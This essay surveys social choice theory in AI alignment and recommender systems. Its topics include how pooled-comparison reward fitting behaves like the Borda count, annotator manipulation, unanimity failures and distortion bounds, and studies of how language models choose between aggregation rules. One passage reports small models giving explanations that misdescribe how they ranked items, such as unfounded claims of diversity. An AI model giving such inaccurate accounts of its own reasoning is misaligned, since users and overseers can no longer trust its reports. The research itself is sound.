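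An annotator can do much more damage by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, which can push the model towards an answer that is nearly worthless to everyone. In the example that proves this, the other annotators' preferences are so weak that their combined strength only equals the maximum that one annotator is allowed to claim. A single liar would have less power over a large group with strong preferences.

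Without further assumptions, no strategyproof method for $k$ annotators can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries. The hard cases resemble the one where everybody ranks the compromise second, so a randomly chosen decider never picks it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the model can adjust every feature of its answers independently. Their method estimates how much each annotator cares about each feature, then takes the median across annotators. To allow for error in these estimates, it chooses the model that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. Nobody can gain by lying if the estimates are perfect. Otherwise, the most anyone can gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator,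 provided the comparisons cover enough different answers.

If $d$ is the number of features, the loss of welfare is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. With ten times as many annotators, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term unchanged.

The assumption about features is also strong, since a model can't make an answer both very short and very detailed. The proof relies on the median approaching the average as more annotators join, which may not happen when tastes are lopsided. If 60% of annotators slightly dislike a feature and 40% love it, the median stays negative and the average stays positive no matter how many people take part.

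### Limiting the damage

A designer can also keep a manipulable rule and calculate how much harm a lie could do. The original framework of Vineis and colleagues assumed honest reports, and their revised paper adds a bound for when some parties lie. It allows each liar to change any of its expected rewards by at most $\delta$. The bound applies to a rule's composite score, the weighted total that the framework uses to compare rules:

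$$\text{score after lying} \;\geq\; S_\tau - \delta G - \frac{\delta^2 \beta}{2\tau^2\mu^2} - \kappa\tau.$$

Here $S_\tau$ is the score of a smoothed version of the rule, which spreads probability over several actions instead of always taking the best. $G$ measures how sensitive the smoothed score is to the liars' rewards, and $\mu$ is the minimum allowed distance between rewards and 0 or 1. A larger $\tau$ means more smoothing, which makes the rule less sensitive to lies but takes it further from the rule in use. The last two terms express this trade-off.

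Vineis and colleagues leave $\beta$ and $\kappa$, which depend on the aggregation rule, to future work. Until someone works them out, a bank can't calculate the guarantee for any particular rule. The designer also has to choose $\delta$, although nothing in the framework stops a party from telling a lie bigger than $\delta$. Because the composite score covers many decisions, it could stay high even if a lie causes one applicant to be denied a loan.

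For a plain sum, it is easier to check each recommendation directly. The full loan leads the smaller one by 0.10. If the bank can lower its score for the full loan and raise its score for the smaller one by $\delta$ each, it can change the recommendation once $\delta$ exceeds 0.05. If the regulator does the same, the threshold falls to 0.025.

### When lying is a practical threat

To profit from a lie, a party has to know the rule, have some idea of what the others will report, and care enough to make the effort. Its report also has to be able to affect the outcome, which is more likely when there are few parties. Companies bidding for radio spectrum meet all these conditions. Governments have auctioned licences worth billions of dollars, and according to the Stanford chapter, bidders have held back bids to keep prices low and used bids to signal to one another.

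People also misreport when much less is at stake. The same chapter describes research by Jason Hartline and colleagues on students who grade each other's work. In one experiment, a student could score 96% for accuracy by giving every classmate 80%, without telling good work from bad. Annotators who are paid per comparison are similarly tempted to save effort, and their careless answers can distort a model even if nobody is trying to steer it.

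In lending, the main risk of misreporting comes from the bank. It handles thousands of applications and can learn how the system responds, while an applicant may apply once and never see the other parties' scores. If only the bank misreports its preferences, the applicant gets the smaller loan.

The designer can make this lie riskier for the bank by requiring it to use the same repayment scores for every applicant. If the bank scored full repayment at 0.55, its reward for a full loan to the safer applicant described earlier would also fall from 0.64 to 0.37, and it could lose a loan it wanted to make. An auditor could also compare the scores with what the bank earned on past loans.

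## Finding the rule hidden in training on pooled comparisons

The designer of the loan system chooses an aggregation rule openly. Training a language model on many people's judgements also applies an aggregation rule, though the developers usually don't choose it openly.

Training starts from a model that can already write. It produces two answers to the same request, an annotator picks the better one, and the developer collects many such choices from many people. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score $r$. The standard method, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that an annotator chooses answer $y$ over answer $z$ with probability

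$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being chosen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, then adjusts the language model to give high-scoring answers more often without moving too far from how it wrote before.

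If the annotators all want the same thing, their disagreements are mistakes, which the fit averages out. The fit still returns a single score when they want different things, even though there is no single true score to find.

### The fitted score follows the Borda count

Suppose an applicant asks a bank's assistant how much to borrow, and the assistant can recommend the full loan, a smaller loan or nothing. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank the answers in that order. The other 40 put the smaller loan first, nothing second and the full loan last. If the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are as follows (only differences between scores matter, so the lowest is set to 0).

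| Answer | Share of wins against the other two | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.6 + 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| Smaller loan | 0.4 + 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| Nothing | 0.4 + 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The smaller loan gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer the full one. The scores predict that the smaller loan will win 58% of the comparisons between the two, but it wins 40%.

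The fit has ranked the answers by their Borda scores, meaning how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a slight change to any one score can't improve the match with the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every answer $y$,

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \text{ beats } z).$$

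The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $y$, and the right side is the number the annotators gave it. For the full loan, the predictions are 0.42 and 0.78, which add up to the true 1.2. If we count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win, the left side becomes the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. Ernst Zermelo used this identity in a 1929 paper on tournament results. For language models it is an idealization, because it assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

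The Borda rule favours answers that few people dislike. In this example, the full loan would need support from more than two-thirds of the annotators to come first. Critics complain that the rule rewards blandness. It also breaks Arrow's independence condition, so the result depends on which answers the developer included in the comparisons. Without "nothing" in the set, the full loan would win by 60 to 40.

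The next stage of training can magnify a small lead. In the ideal case, it multiplies the model's original probability of giving each answer by $e^{s\,r}$, where $s$ measures how strongly the developer favors answers with higher $r$, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the assistant starts by giving the three answers equally often, it ends up recommending the smaller loan 51% of the time and the full loan 38% when $s = 1$. When $s = 10$, it recommends the smaller loan 95% of the time.

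Many developers treat minority choices as noise, so they first replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. The full loan beats both alternatives, so it comes first. This step looks like data cleaning, but it changes the assistant's advice even though the annotators and answers stay the same.

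### Recruitment sets the weights

The recommendation depends just as much on the make-up of the pool. The Borda fit recommends the smaller loan when 60 annotators rank the full loan first, and the full loan when 70 do.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* generalizes this. Under its assumptions, a model trained on pooled comparisons gives each person the same average welfare as drawing a random annotator for each question and following that annotator's choice. An annotator's chance of being drawn is their share of the labels on that question.

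The loan example shows how this can be true. The fitted scores give the wrong result for the comparison between the two loans, but the right total number of wins for each answer. If questions about all three pairs come up equally often, each person's average welfare depends only on those totals.

The result still assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and it requires the reward model to use the same features. Users must also ask the same mix of questions that the annotators saw, and the finished model must choose between two answers with the fitted probabilities. If a developer makes the model favour the higher-scoring answer more often than that, the equivalence no longer holds, and a minority can lose the share of decisions that a random draw would have given it.

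Where the assumptions roughly hold, an AI developer distributes votes when it hires annotators. Someone who labels 1,000 comparisons has ten times the weight of someone who labels 100. If annotators choose their own questions, the weights also differ by topic, so people who work in banks could label most of the lending questions even in a pool that is balanced overall. Participants at 412 Food Rescue debated how many votes each group should have, but an AI developer can make the same decision through a staffing contract without anyone noticing it.

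### Near-duplicates count as extra opponents

Borda scores depend on how many versions of each answer are in the comparisons. When 70 annotators prefer the full loan, it beats the smaller loan by 1.4 wins to 1.3. If the developer adds a paraphrase of "nothing", the smaller loan leads by 2.3 to 2.1, even though no annotator has changed their mind. This happens because the smaller loan beats "nothing" every time, while the full loan does so only 70% of the time.

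Language models often produce such paraphrases, because their answers tend to cluster around a few ideas. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates, and they proposed a weighted version. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the set. Two paraphrases of "nothing" then share roughly the weight that one had before, so the full loan ranks first again. In a small test with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the standard fit's scores much more than the weighted fit's.

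The remedy requires a measure of how close two answers are, and the guarantee holds only if people's preferences change gradually with that distance. "You should take this loan" and "You shouldn't take this loan" have nearly identical wording but give opposite advice. If the measure treated them as near-duplicates, the weighting would do harm.

### Scoring an answer below one that everybody likes less

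As long as every answer can have its own score, the fit respects unanimity, because the Borda rule does. But a real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it uses one formula to calculate every score from the answer's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that unanimity can then fail. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fit can give one answer a higher score even though every annotator prefers the other, and this is true for practically any standard way of penalizing errors.

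*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, by Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy, shows what goes wrong in a simpler way. The version below uses one annotator, who gives friendliness a weight of 0.5 and accuracy a weight of 1. The squares of the two fitted weights must add up to 1.

| Answer | Friendliness | Accuracy | Annotator's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
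| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The best fit puts almost all the available weight on friendliness, with weights of about 1.00 for friendliness and 0.06 for the other attribute. Increasing the friendliness weight improves the fit most because answer A differs from the other two mostly in friendliness. The fit ranks B above C, although the only annotator prefers C, because the two answers are so alike that reversing them barely worsens the fit.

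This can happen even if developers don't impose a budget, because disagreement also limits the weights. When annotators split on a pair, large weights make the fit too confident in predictions that will often be wrong, so the best fit keeps the weights small. Ge and colleagues' construction uses six answers and two opposed groups. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) noted in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof gives the wrong weights for one group, but they consider the error correctable. Using majority labels doesn't solve the problem, since Ge and colleagues also proved that every rule that depends only on which answer wins each majority vote violates unanimity in some case.

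Formulas richer than a weighted sum can also violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two up, if their parameters are bounded. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks. Their counterexamples get larger as the formula gets more complex, and a polynomial of degree 10 takes 112 carefully placed answers. The theorems therefore prove that failure is possible but don't establish how often it happens.

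Unanimity is also rare in a large pool of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when a developer trains a model on a few written principles and treats each principle as a voter. An answer could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

Ge and colleagues' remedy fills the ranking one place at a time, starting from the top. Among the answers that some weighted sum could put in first place without contradicting a unanimous preference, it chooses the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. It fills each later place in the same way. The resulting ranking respects unanimity and follows the majority's ranking whenever there is one that a weighted sum can express. The method assumes that each annotator's ranking fits a weighted sum, and it replaces the usual fitting procedure. Also, two halves of a pool can produce the same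 ranking while the whole pool produces a different one.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual procedure and change the data. If the differences between compared answers point in all directions equally often and all have the same size, a weighted sum never reverses a unanimous preference, provided at least two voters disagree about something. Equalizing the sizes is easy, but covering all directions may require new comparisons. The proof treats the ideal case, and there is no estimate yet of how much data would be needed to come close to it. The majority's ranking can still lose, but they doubt that this is a defect. With two opposed camps, a rule that always followed the majority would reverse itself completely when support for one camp moved from 49% to 51%.

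Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each answer's score. If three answers lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a weighted sum can rank them only upwards or downwards, which leaves out four of the six possible rankings. Adding 1.001 to the middle answer's score puts it first. Their method finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as it can keep without a cycle. But it can't calculate corrections for answers that weren't in the data, so the deployed reward has to omit them and loses that guarantee. A second version adjusts the formula itself to make fewer mistakes, though it doesn't restore the guarantee. On a real dataset with each annotator's labels recorded, it broke about 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the standard fit.

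### How far welfare can fall short

A developer might accept all of this if the model served people well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly it can fail to. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any model could achieve, divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user chooses $y$ over $z$ with probability

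$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(y)-u(z))}}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. At $\beta = 5$, someone who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable, because comparisons reveal so little about how strongly people feel. Suppose 2.5% of users get 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The few choose A almost every time and the many lean only slightly against it, so at $\beta = 5$ A wins about half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another. If each person makes one comparison, no method can tell A from the rest, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times as high. The general bound from this construction is

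$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ once $\beta$ is large.

| Method | Free to move away from the starting model | Required to stay near it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Between about $\beta$ and the order of $\beta^2$ | At least exponential in $\beta$, or unbounded |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |

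The exponential entry comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model can give. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and almost everyone gets 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, while one user in 5,000 gets 1 from B and nothing from the others. Suppose also that C appears in the comparisons 100,000 times as often as A or B. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, which both almost always lose. B loses slightly less often because a few users strongly prefer it, so it gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never produces C and training must keep it close to its original behavior, training moves it to B, which has an average utility of 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for A. In a variant where the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, the loss has no limit even for a fixed $\beta$.

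These populations are built to make the method fail, so the bounds don't estimate the loss in deployed models. But the mismatch is worth checking for whenever the compared answers come from a source other than the model in training. Gölz and colleagues also point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, used the same fit to rank language models and, by design, showed new and highly ranked models more often.

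### Training against an opponent

Nash learning from human feedback aims for a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any permitted rival, without giving each answer a score. In practice, developers approach this by training the model against versions of itself. For a fixed list of answers, and with no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, the result is a maximal lottery, a long-established voting rule. If one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. In a cycle like the one in the restaurant case, it spreads the probability over the answers involved.

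The welfare bound holds because the Nash model wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. If that rival's average utility were higher by more than a factor of about $\beta/2$, it would win more than half of its comparisons with the Nash model. The Nash model's average utility must therefore be within this factor of the rival's. The proof doesn't assume anything about how the developer sampled the pairs.

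Nash training does not favor compromise. In the loan example, the full loan beats both alternatives by 60 to 40, so a Nash-trained assistant with no limit on how far training can move it would recommend the full loan every time, even though 40 annotators rank it last. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the probabilities the lottery gives the other answers, but adding near-copies can, however close they are. When majority preferences form a cycle, the advice depends on chance.

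Training for the worst-off group protects the 40 directly. The developer sorts annotators into groups, by demographics or by patterns in their choices, fits a separate reward for each group, and trains the model to maximize the lowest of these rewards. Suppose the 60 score the full loan at 1, the smaller loan at 0.6 and no loan at 0, while the 40 score them at 0, 1 and 0.6. The model then recommends the smaller loan, because its lowest score is 0.6 and the lowest score for each of the other options is 0.

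The developer has to record who gave which label, which pooled training did not require. The separately fitted rewards also have no common zero, so someone must choose the baseline that determines which group counts as worst off. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat this approach as a special case of the floors described earlier, with the floor set at the highest level everyone can reach at once. Since a few people already accounted for most of the loss from lower floors, a small group with unusual preferences could largely determine how the model behaves for everyone else.

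## Testing the system on cases where the rules disagree

A bank can buy a recommender without knowing which rule it follows, and a language model asked for a joint recommendation may follow no fixed rule. Most test cases reveal little about how either system chooses. If every party likes the same action best, the sum, maximin and the Nash product all select it. To tell the rules apart, a tester needs cases where they select different actions.

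In the loan table, the plain sum favours the full loan, while maximin and the Nash product favour the smaller one, so a system's recommendation rules out either the sum or the other two. Separating maximin from the product takes a second case, such as a choice between action A, with rewards of 0.30, 1.00 and 1.00, and action B, with rewards of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.40. The sum and the product both favour A, while maximin favours B. A system that picks the smaller loan and then A has behaved like the product, although priority with an exponent of 0.45 would give the same two answers.

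The tester also needs control cases where the rules agree. If the system often gets those wrong, its answers in the cases where the rules disagree are weak evidence that it follows any rule.

### Results for each party

Researchers have mostly judged recommenders by how well they serve the person who receives the recommendation. *De-centering the (Traditional) user* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the results separately for every group affected. For a music service, these groups could include songwriters, record labels, listeners and concert venues. The evaluator asks each group what it values, turns the answers into measures, and checks with the group that the measures distinguish good results from bad ones.

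The tests produce a list of scores, which may be all the evaluator needs. To compare two systems by a single figure, the evaluator can take a weighted sum of the scores or turn some of them into minimum requirements. Burke and colleagues show how a single figure can hide a worse result for customers. Their simulated shop recommends the most profitable items above a cut-off for predicted customer rating. Profit peaks at a cut-off of 4.5, because 4.9 leaves few profitable items to choose from and 3.0 lets in items that customers ignore. An evaluator who looked only at profit would choose 4.5, although customers get more relevant recommendations at 4.9.

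Even a separate average for each party can hide bad outcomes for some people. Suppose 100 applicants each have the same rewards as the one in the loan table. If all of them get the smaller loan, their average reward is 0.60. If 58 get the full loan and the bank refuses the other 42, the average is also 0.60. The report should therefore also show how many applicants received very low rewards.

### The loan and infant-health experiments

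Vineis and colleagues compared decision strategies on the Lending Club data. Some used only the predicted repayment or served only one party. The others were compromise rules, including maximin, the Nash product, Nash bargaining, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and distance from the ideal. They measured accuracy, the gap in approval rates between demographic groups, profit, losses, and the shares of applicants who got full loans and who got smaller ones. For comparison, they added an "oracle" that pairs each repayment outcome with one correct action.

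Averaged over four runs, the strategies that ignored compromise tended to do best on accuracy but worse on the gap between groups, and they recommended a narrower range of actions. A more powerful prediction model or more training data improved accuracy and profit for the single-objective strategies, but didn't improve the other measures as much or clearly change how the compromise rules compared with one another.

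Part of this pattern follows from the design. A strategy that acts on predicted repayment should do well on a measure that defines the correct action by repayment. The regulator's reward function already values access to credit for vulnerable groups, so rules that include it have a built-in advantage on the fairness measure. The measures also show directly how the bank fares, through profit and loss, while a reader has to use the approval rates to infer how applicants fare.

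The health experiment used data from a randomized trial of home visits and infants' cognitive test scores. The system used 25 facts about each child and family to recommend visits or no visits. Each family's outcome was known only with visits or only without them, so a model had to estimate the effect of the visits. The healthcare provider's reward rose with the child's improvement and fell with cost, the policymaker's gave extra weight to equity between groups, and the parent's depended only on the child's result. Maximizing test scores alone meant recommending visits for everyone. Vineis and colleagues used the other strategies to show how the choice of rule changes who gets visits and how the benefits spread across groups, but they did not name a best rule.

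Vineis and colleagues invented the rewards in both experiments, and the lending results changed when the rewards did. In one variant, where the bank valued a loan only if it expected full repayment and the applicant wanted approval however unlikely repayment was, the trade-off between performance and fairness became sharper. The experiments show how the rules behave for these imagined parties, but not whether real applicants or parents would be better off.

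### Weights one level up

The framework picks the rule with the highest weighted score across the measures. Suppose the measures are the three parties' average rewards, and every past case matches the loan table. Among the candidate rules, the sum recommends the full loan, maximin recommends the smaller loan, and Nash bargaining with refusal as the disagreement point recommends refusal. After the framework's usual rescaling, the candidates score as follows.

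| Weights on the measures (bank, applicant, regulator) | Sum | Maximin | Nash bargaining | Rule selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 1.00 | Maximin |
| 1, 2, 1 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 1.00 | Sum |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.00 | Nash bargaining |

A user can therefore get any of the three rules by changing the weights on the measures. When the measures are the parties' average rewards, the user has in effect already accepted a weighted sum. Once the scale of each measure is fixed, a weighted sum with matching weights picks the highest-scoring action in every case, so maximin can at best tie with it. This argument doesn't cover measures that aren't averages of separate cases, such as the gap in approval rates. Vineis and colleagues write that their candidates include a weighted sum, but the list of compromise rules in their appendix doesn't include one.

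The weights matter less when the measures are strongly correlated. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) trained a small language model on people's ratings of group recommendations and used it to choose among six rules for each group. For each rule's recommendation, the model predicted how people would rate its fairness, how satisfied the group would be and whether its members would agree. The system weighted the three predictions equally and applied the rule with the highest average. The correlations between the predictions were 0.64 to 0.78, so other weights would often have led to the same rule.

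The researchers then showed 284 people imaginary groups of five choosing a restaurant. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the fairness of the model's selections at 0.82 on average, compared with 0.61 for a rule where members take turns choosing and 0.51 for the sum. The overall difference between the rules wasn't statistically significant, but the model's selections did score higher than the sum in groups split into two camps. Participants were rating choices made for other people, and members of the losing camp might have given lower ratings.

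### Who may choose the rule

When two people ask a language model for one recommendation, they usually don't tell it how to combine their preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested what three models do in this situation. In one case, the first person gives option C a score of 1 and option D a score of 4, and the second gives them 9 and 4. C has the higher total, 10 to 8, but D is better for the less satisfied person.

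Du built 1,000 cases from random scores and another 1,000 from the ratings of pairs of MovieLens users who had seen the same films. In each case, two people had to choose one of five options. In each set, the sum and maximin rules disagreed in 600 cases. In another 200, both people had the same favourite, and in the last 200 their favourites differed but the rules agreed. Du tested each model on every case under three conditions, which gave 18,000 responses.

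When nobody had said who should choose the rule, the models usually committed to one option even in the disputed cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 93.3% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 96.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 97.9%. When users kept the choice for themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol committed in one of 1,200 disputed cases and the other two never did. The models almost always explained which rule led to which option and asked the user to choose. When users left the choice to the model, all three committed every time.

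In the second condition, the prompt told the models to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices, so the low figures there show that the models can follow an instruction. They rarely declined to recommend an option without it. The models still made recommendations under this instruction in the control cases. When both people had the same favourite, GPT committed to an option in 100% of cases, Claude in 98.5% and Qwen in 82.8%. When the favourites differed but the two rules agreed, the rates were 1.0% for GPT, 65.3% for Claude and 20.3% for Qwen. GPT's caution there isn't necessarily a mistake, since a third rule might have picked another option.

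Letting the model choose didn't determine which option it would favour. The table shows how often its committed answers matched the option with the highest sum in cases where the rules disagreed. Nearly all the other answers matched the maximin option.

| Model | Random scores, nobody assigned the choice | Random scores, model chooses | Film ratings, nobody assigned the choice | Film ratings, model chooses |
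|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Using only random scores, a tester would have concluded that GPT adds up preferences, but it did so in little more than half of the film cases. An answer that matches maximin's choice also doesn't prove that a model is following a rule that considers only the worse-off person. In Du's example, maximin and the Nash product both favour D, the Nash product by 16 to 9.

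When Du repeated an identical prompt, the model's choice changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 10.0% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. If a bank used such a model on disputed applications, some applicants with identical files would get different answers. Describing the options as restaurants or trips also changed some choices, though part of that change is the same run-to-run variation.

### Applying a rule and explaining it

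The three models could do the calculations, so calculation errors don't explain these results. When Du named the rule, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials, though each case had only ten ratings. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) gave four small models 1,000 groups with between 10 and 400 ratings and told them which of four rules to apply. Accuracy ranged from 56% for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 to 83% for Phi-4, and all four models did worse with 100 or more ratings.

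Accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt was written. With 400 ratings, Phi-4 was right 40% of the time when the prompt listed the ratings by item and 16% when it listed them by person. On groups with 50 items, three worked examples raised its accuracy from 57% to 85%. These models are far smaller than the ones Du tested, so the figures are a poor guide to how current leading systems perform. Still, a designer who has already chosen a formula has little reason to have a language model calculate the result, since a few lines of code will do it without errors.

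A model that chooses its own rule may also describe that rule badly. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, asked four small models for a top-ten list and an explanation for each of 1,500 groups. Three of the models produced lists that mostly resembled those obtained by adding the members' ratings, and many explanations mentioned averaging, which gives the same order as adding when everyone has rated everything. But with 25 items, 76% of Llama's explanations cited popularity without defining it. With 75 items, 64% of Mistral's explanations included a claim that the list had been made diverse. The items had no names or descriptions, so that claim could only have been based on the ratings.

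The match with the sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because options with high totals often have high minimums too. For 25 items, these three models' lists scored 0.89 to 0.92 for similarity to the sum's list, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.79 to 0.82 for similarity to maximin's. Cases like Du's, where the rules disagree, are therefore more informative.

### What fairness benchmarks measure

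In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 AI models assign tasks to 12 smaller ones. The benchmark treats each task as a benefit, like a chance to work. It measures efficiency by correct answers relative to cost, and fairness by how evenly the tasks are spread. The final score is the product of the two.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
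| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has had fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put efficiency ahead of equality. But no model scored above 70 on efficiency, while a simple rule that favoured the most efficient recipients scored 122. A model that sacrifices equality for so little efficiency may just be allocating badly. Shi and colleagues found a likely reason: some highly rated chat models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their actual performance. The allocators also saw only the three most recent rounds.

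The leaderboard ranking also depends on how it combines fairness and efficiency. Kimi-K2 comes first on fairness alone and Hunyuan-TurboS on efficiency alone, while DeepSeek-V3 comes first when the two scores are multiplied. Prompts that threatened a penalty for inequality also changed the results, raising fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models and lowering efficiency by 6.26.

How the tester asks the question can affect the result as much as which model is tested. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to divide goods fairly among people who valued them differently. In one problem, only one division made everyone equally well off. About 33% of human participants in an earlier study had proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it in one of 100 answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did.

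When the researchers listed the possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it more than 70% of the time in most of them. Llama and Gemini still almost never chose it. The first test had probably measured how well GPT-4o and Claude could find an equal division more than how willing they were to choose one. A loan recommender picks from a fixed list, so the second test is closer to its task. These four models are long out of date, and Du's audit of newer ones used a different task, so neither study shows whether current models would divide goods more equally.

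### Fairness aims as voters

Some recommender systems explicitly use voting rules. In *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) used data from a site where people fund small loans. They set three aims: placing a loan of more than \$5,000 near the top of lenders' lists, giving loans from countries with low funding rates equally good positions, and drawing 20% of recommendations from sectors that struggle to get funded. For each lender, the system first chooses which aims to apply. It then ranks loans by what the lender is likely to want and combines that ranking with the rankings from the chosen aims.

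The Borda rule improved fairness least but preserved accuracy somewhat better than the Copeland rule. The best results came from adding a fixed bonus to the score of each loan that an aim protects, instead of combining rankings. This raised the overall fairness score above 0.9 with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Always following the aim that had been met least so far also produced strong fairness, but it reduced accuracy because it ignored the lender's preferences. The three combining methods ranked in much the same order on film data.

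These results aren't enough to conclude that adding scores is better than voting, because the designers also chose the size of the bonus and gave the lender's ranking 1.5 times the weight of the aims under the Borda rule. The single fairness score can also hide a neglected aim. If it is calculated by averaging the square roots of the separate scores and squaring the result, a common formula for this kind of summary, it could be 0.90 with two aims fully met and the third at only 0.72. Aird and colleagues left out the separate scores to save space. They call their choice of fairness measures "somewhat arbitrary" and say they haven't yet fully consulted the stakeholders.

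### What to disclose, and when to hand back the choice

A loan officer who sees only "full loan" can't tell that the recommendation depends on a disputed rule. The system should show each party's expected reward under each action, along with the rule, the weights and the source of the rewards. For this applicant, it should add that the full loan scores slightly higher under the sum, while the smaller loan scores higher under maximin and the Nash product. The applicant should also be able to see this information and who chose the rule. The system should generate it from the calculation itself, since a language model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

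Companies rarely disclose this much. Spotify has stated that commercial considerations may influence its recommendations, which Burke and colleagues cite as an unusual case of openness. They consider it an open question how to share results without encouraging suppliers, who might misdescribe their products to exploit a rule they know. In lending, secrecy mostly keeps the rule from applicants, since the bank can learn much of it from experience.

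The system doesn't need to ask which rule to use if the parties have already agreed on one, or if every rule they would accept picks the same action. It should hand the choice back when the rules pick different actions, the difference matters to somebody, and nobody has authorized the system to decide. Du's models did this well when told to, so a designer could make it the default.

Whoever chooses between the rules can pick the one that suits them, though. In Du's example, one of the two people is asking on behalf of both. That person gave D a 4 and C a 1, so they may favour maximin once they learn that it leads to D. Likewise, a system that refers disputed loans to a loan officer lets the bank's employee choose. For a single dinner, the assistant can show both people the two restaurants and the case for each. For thousands of loans, the bank, borrowers' groups and the regulator could agree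 on a rule in advance, after seeing how each party would have fared under each candidate rule in past cases. The participants at 412 Food Rescue similarly proposed voting shares for donations in general, not for one delivery. A bank would still know which rules tend to favour banks, so the parties also need to settle beforehand who decides if they can't agree.
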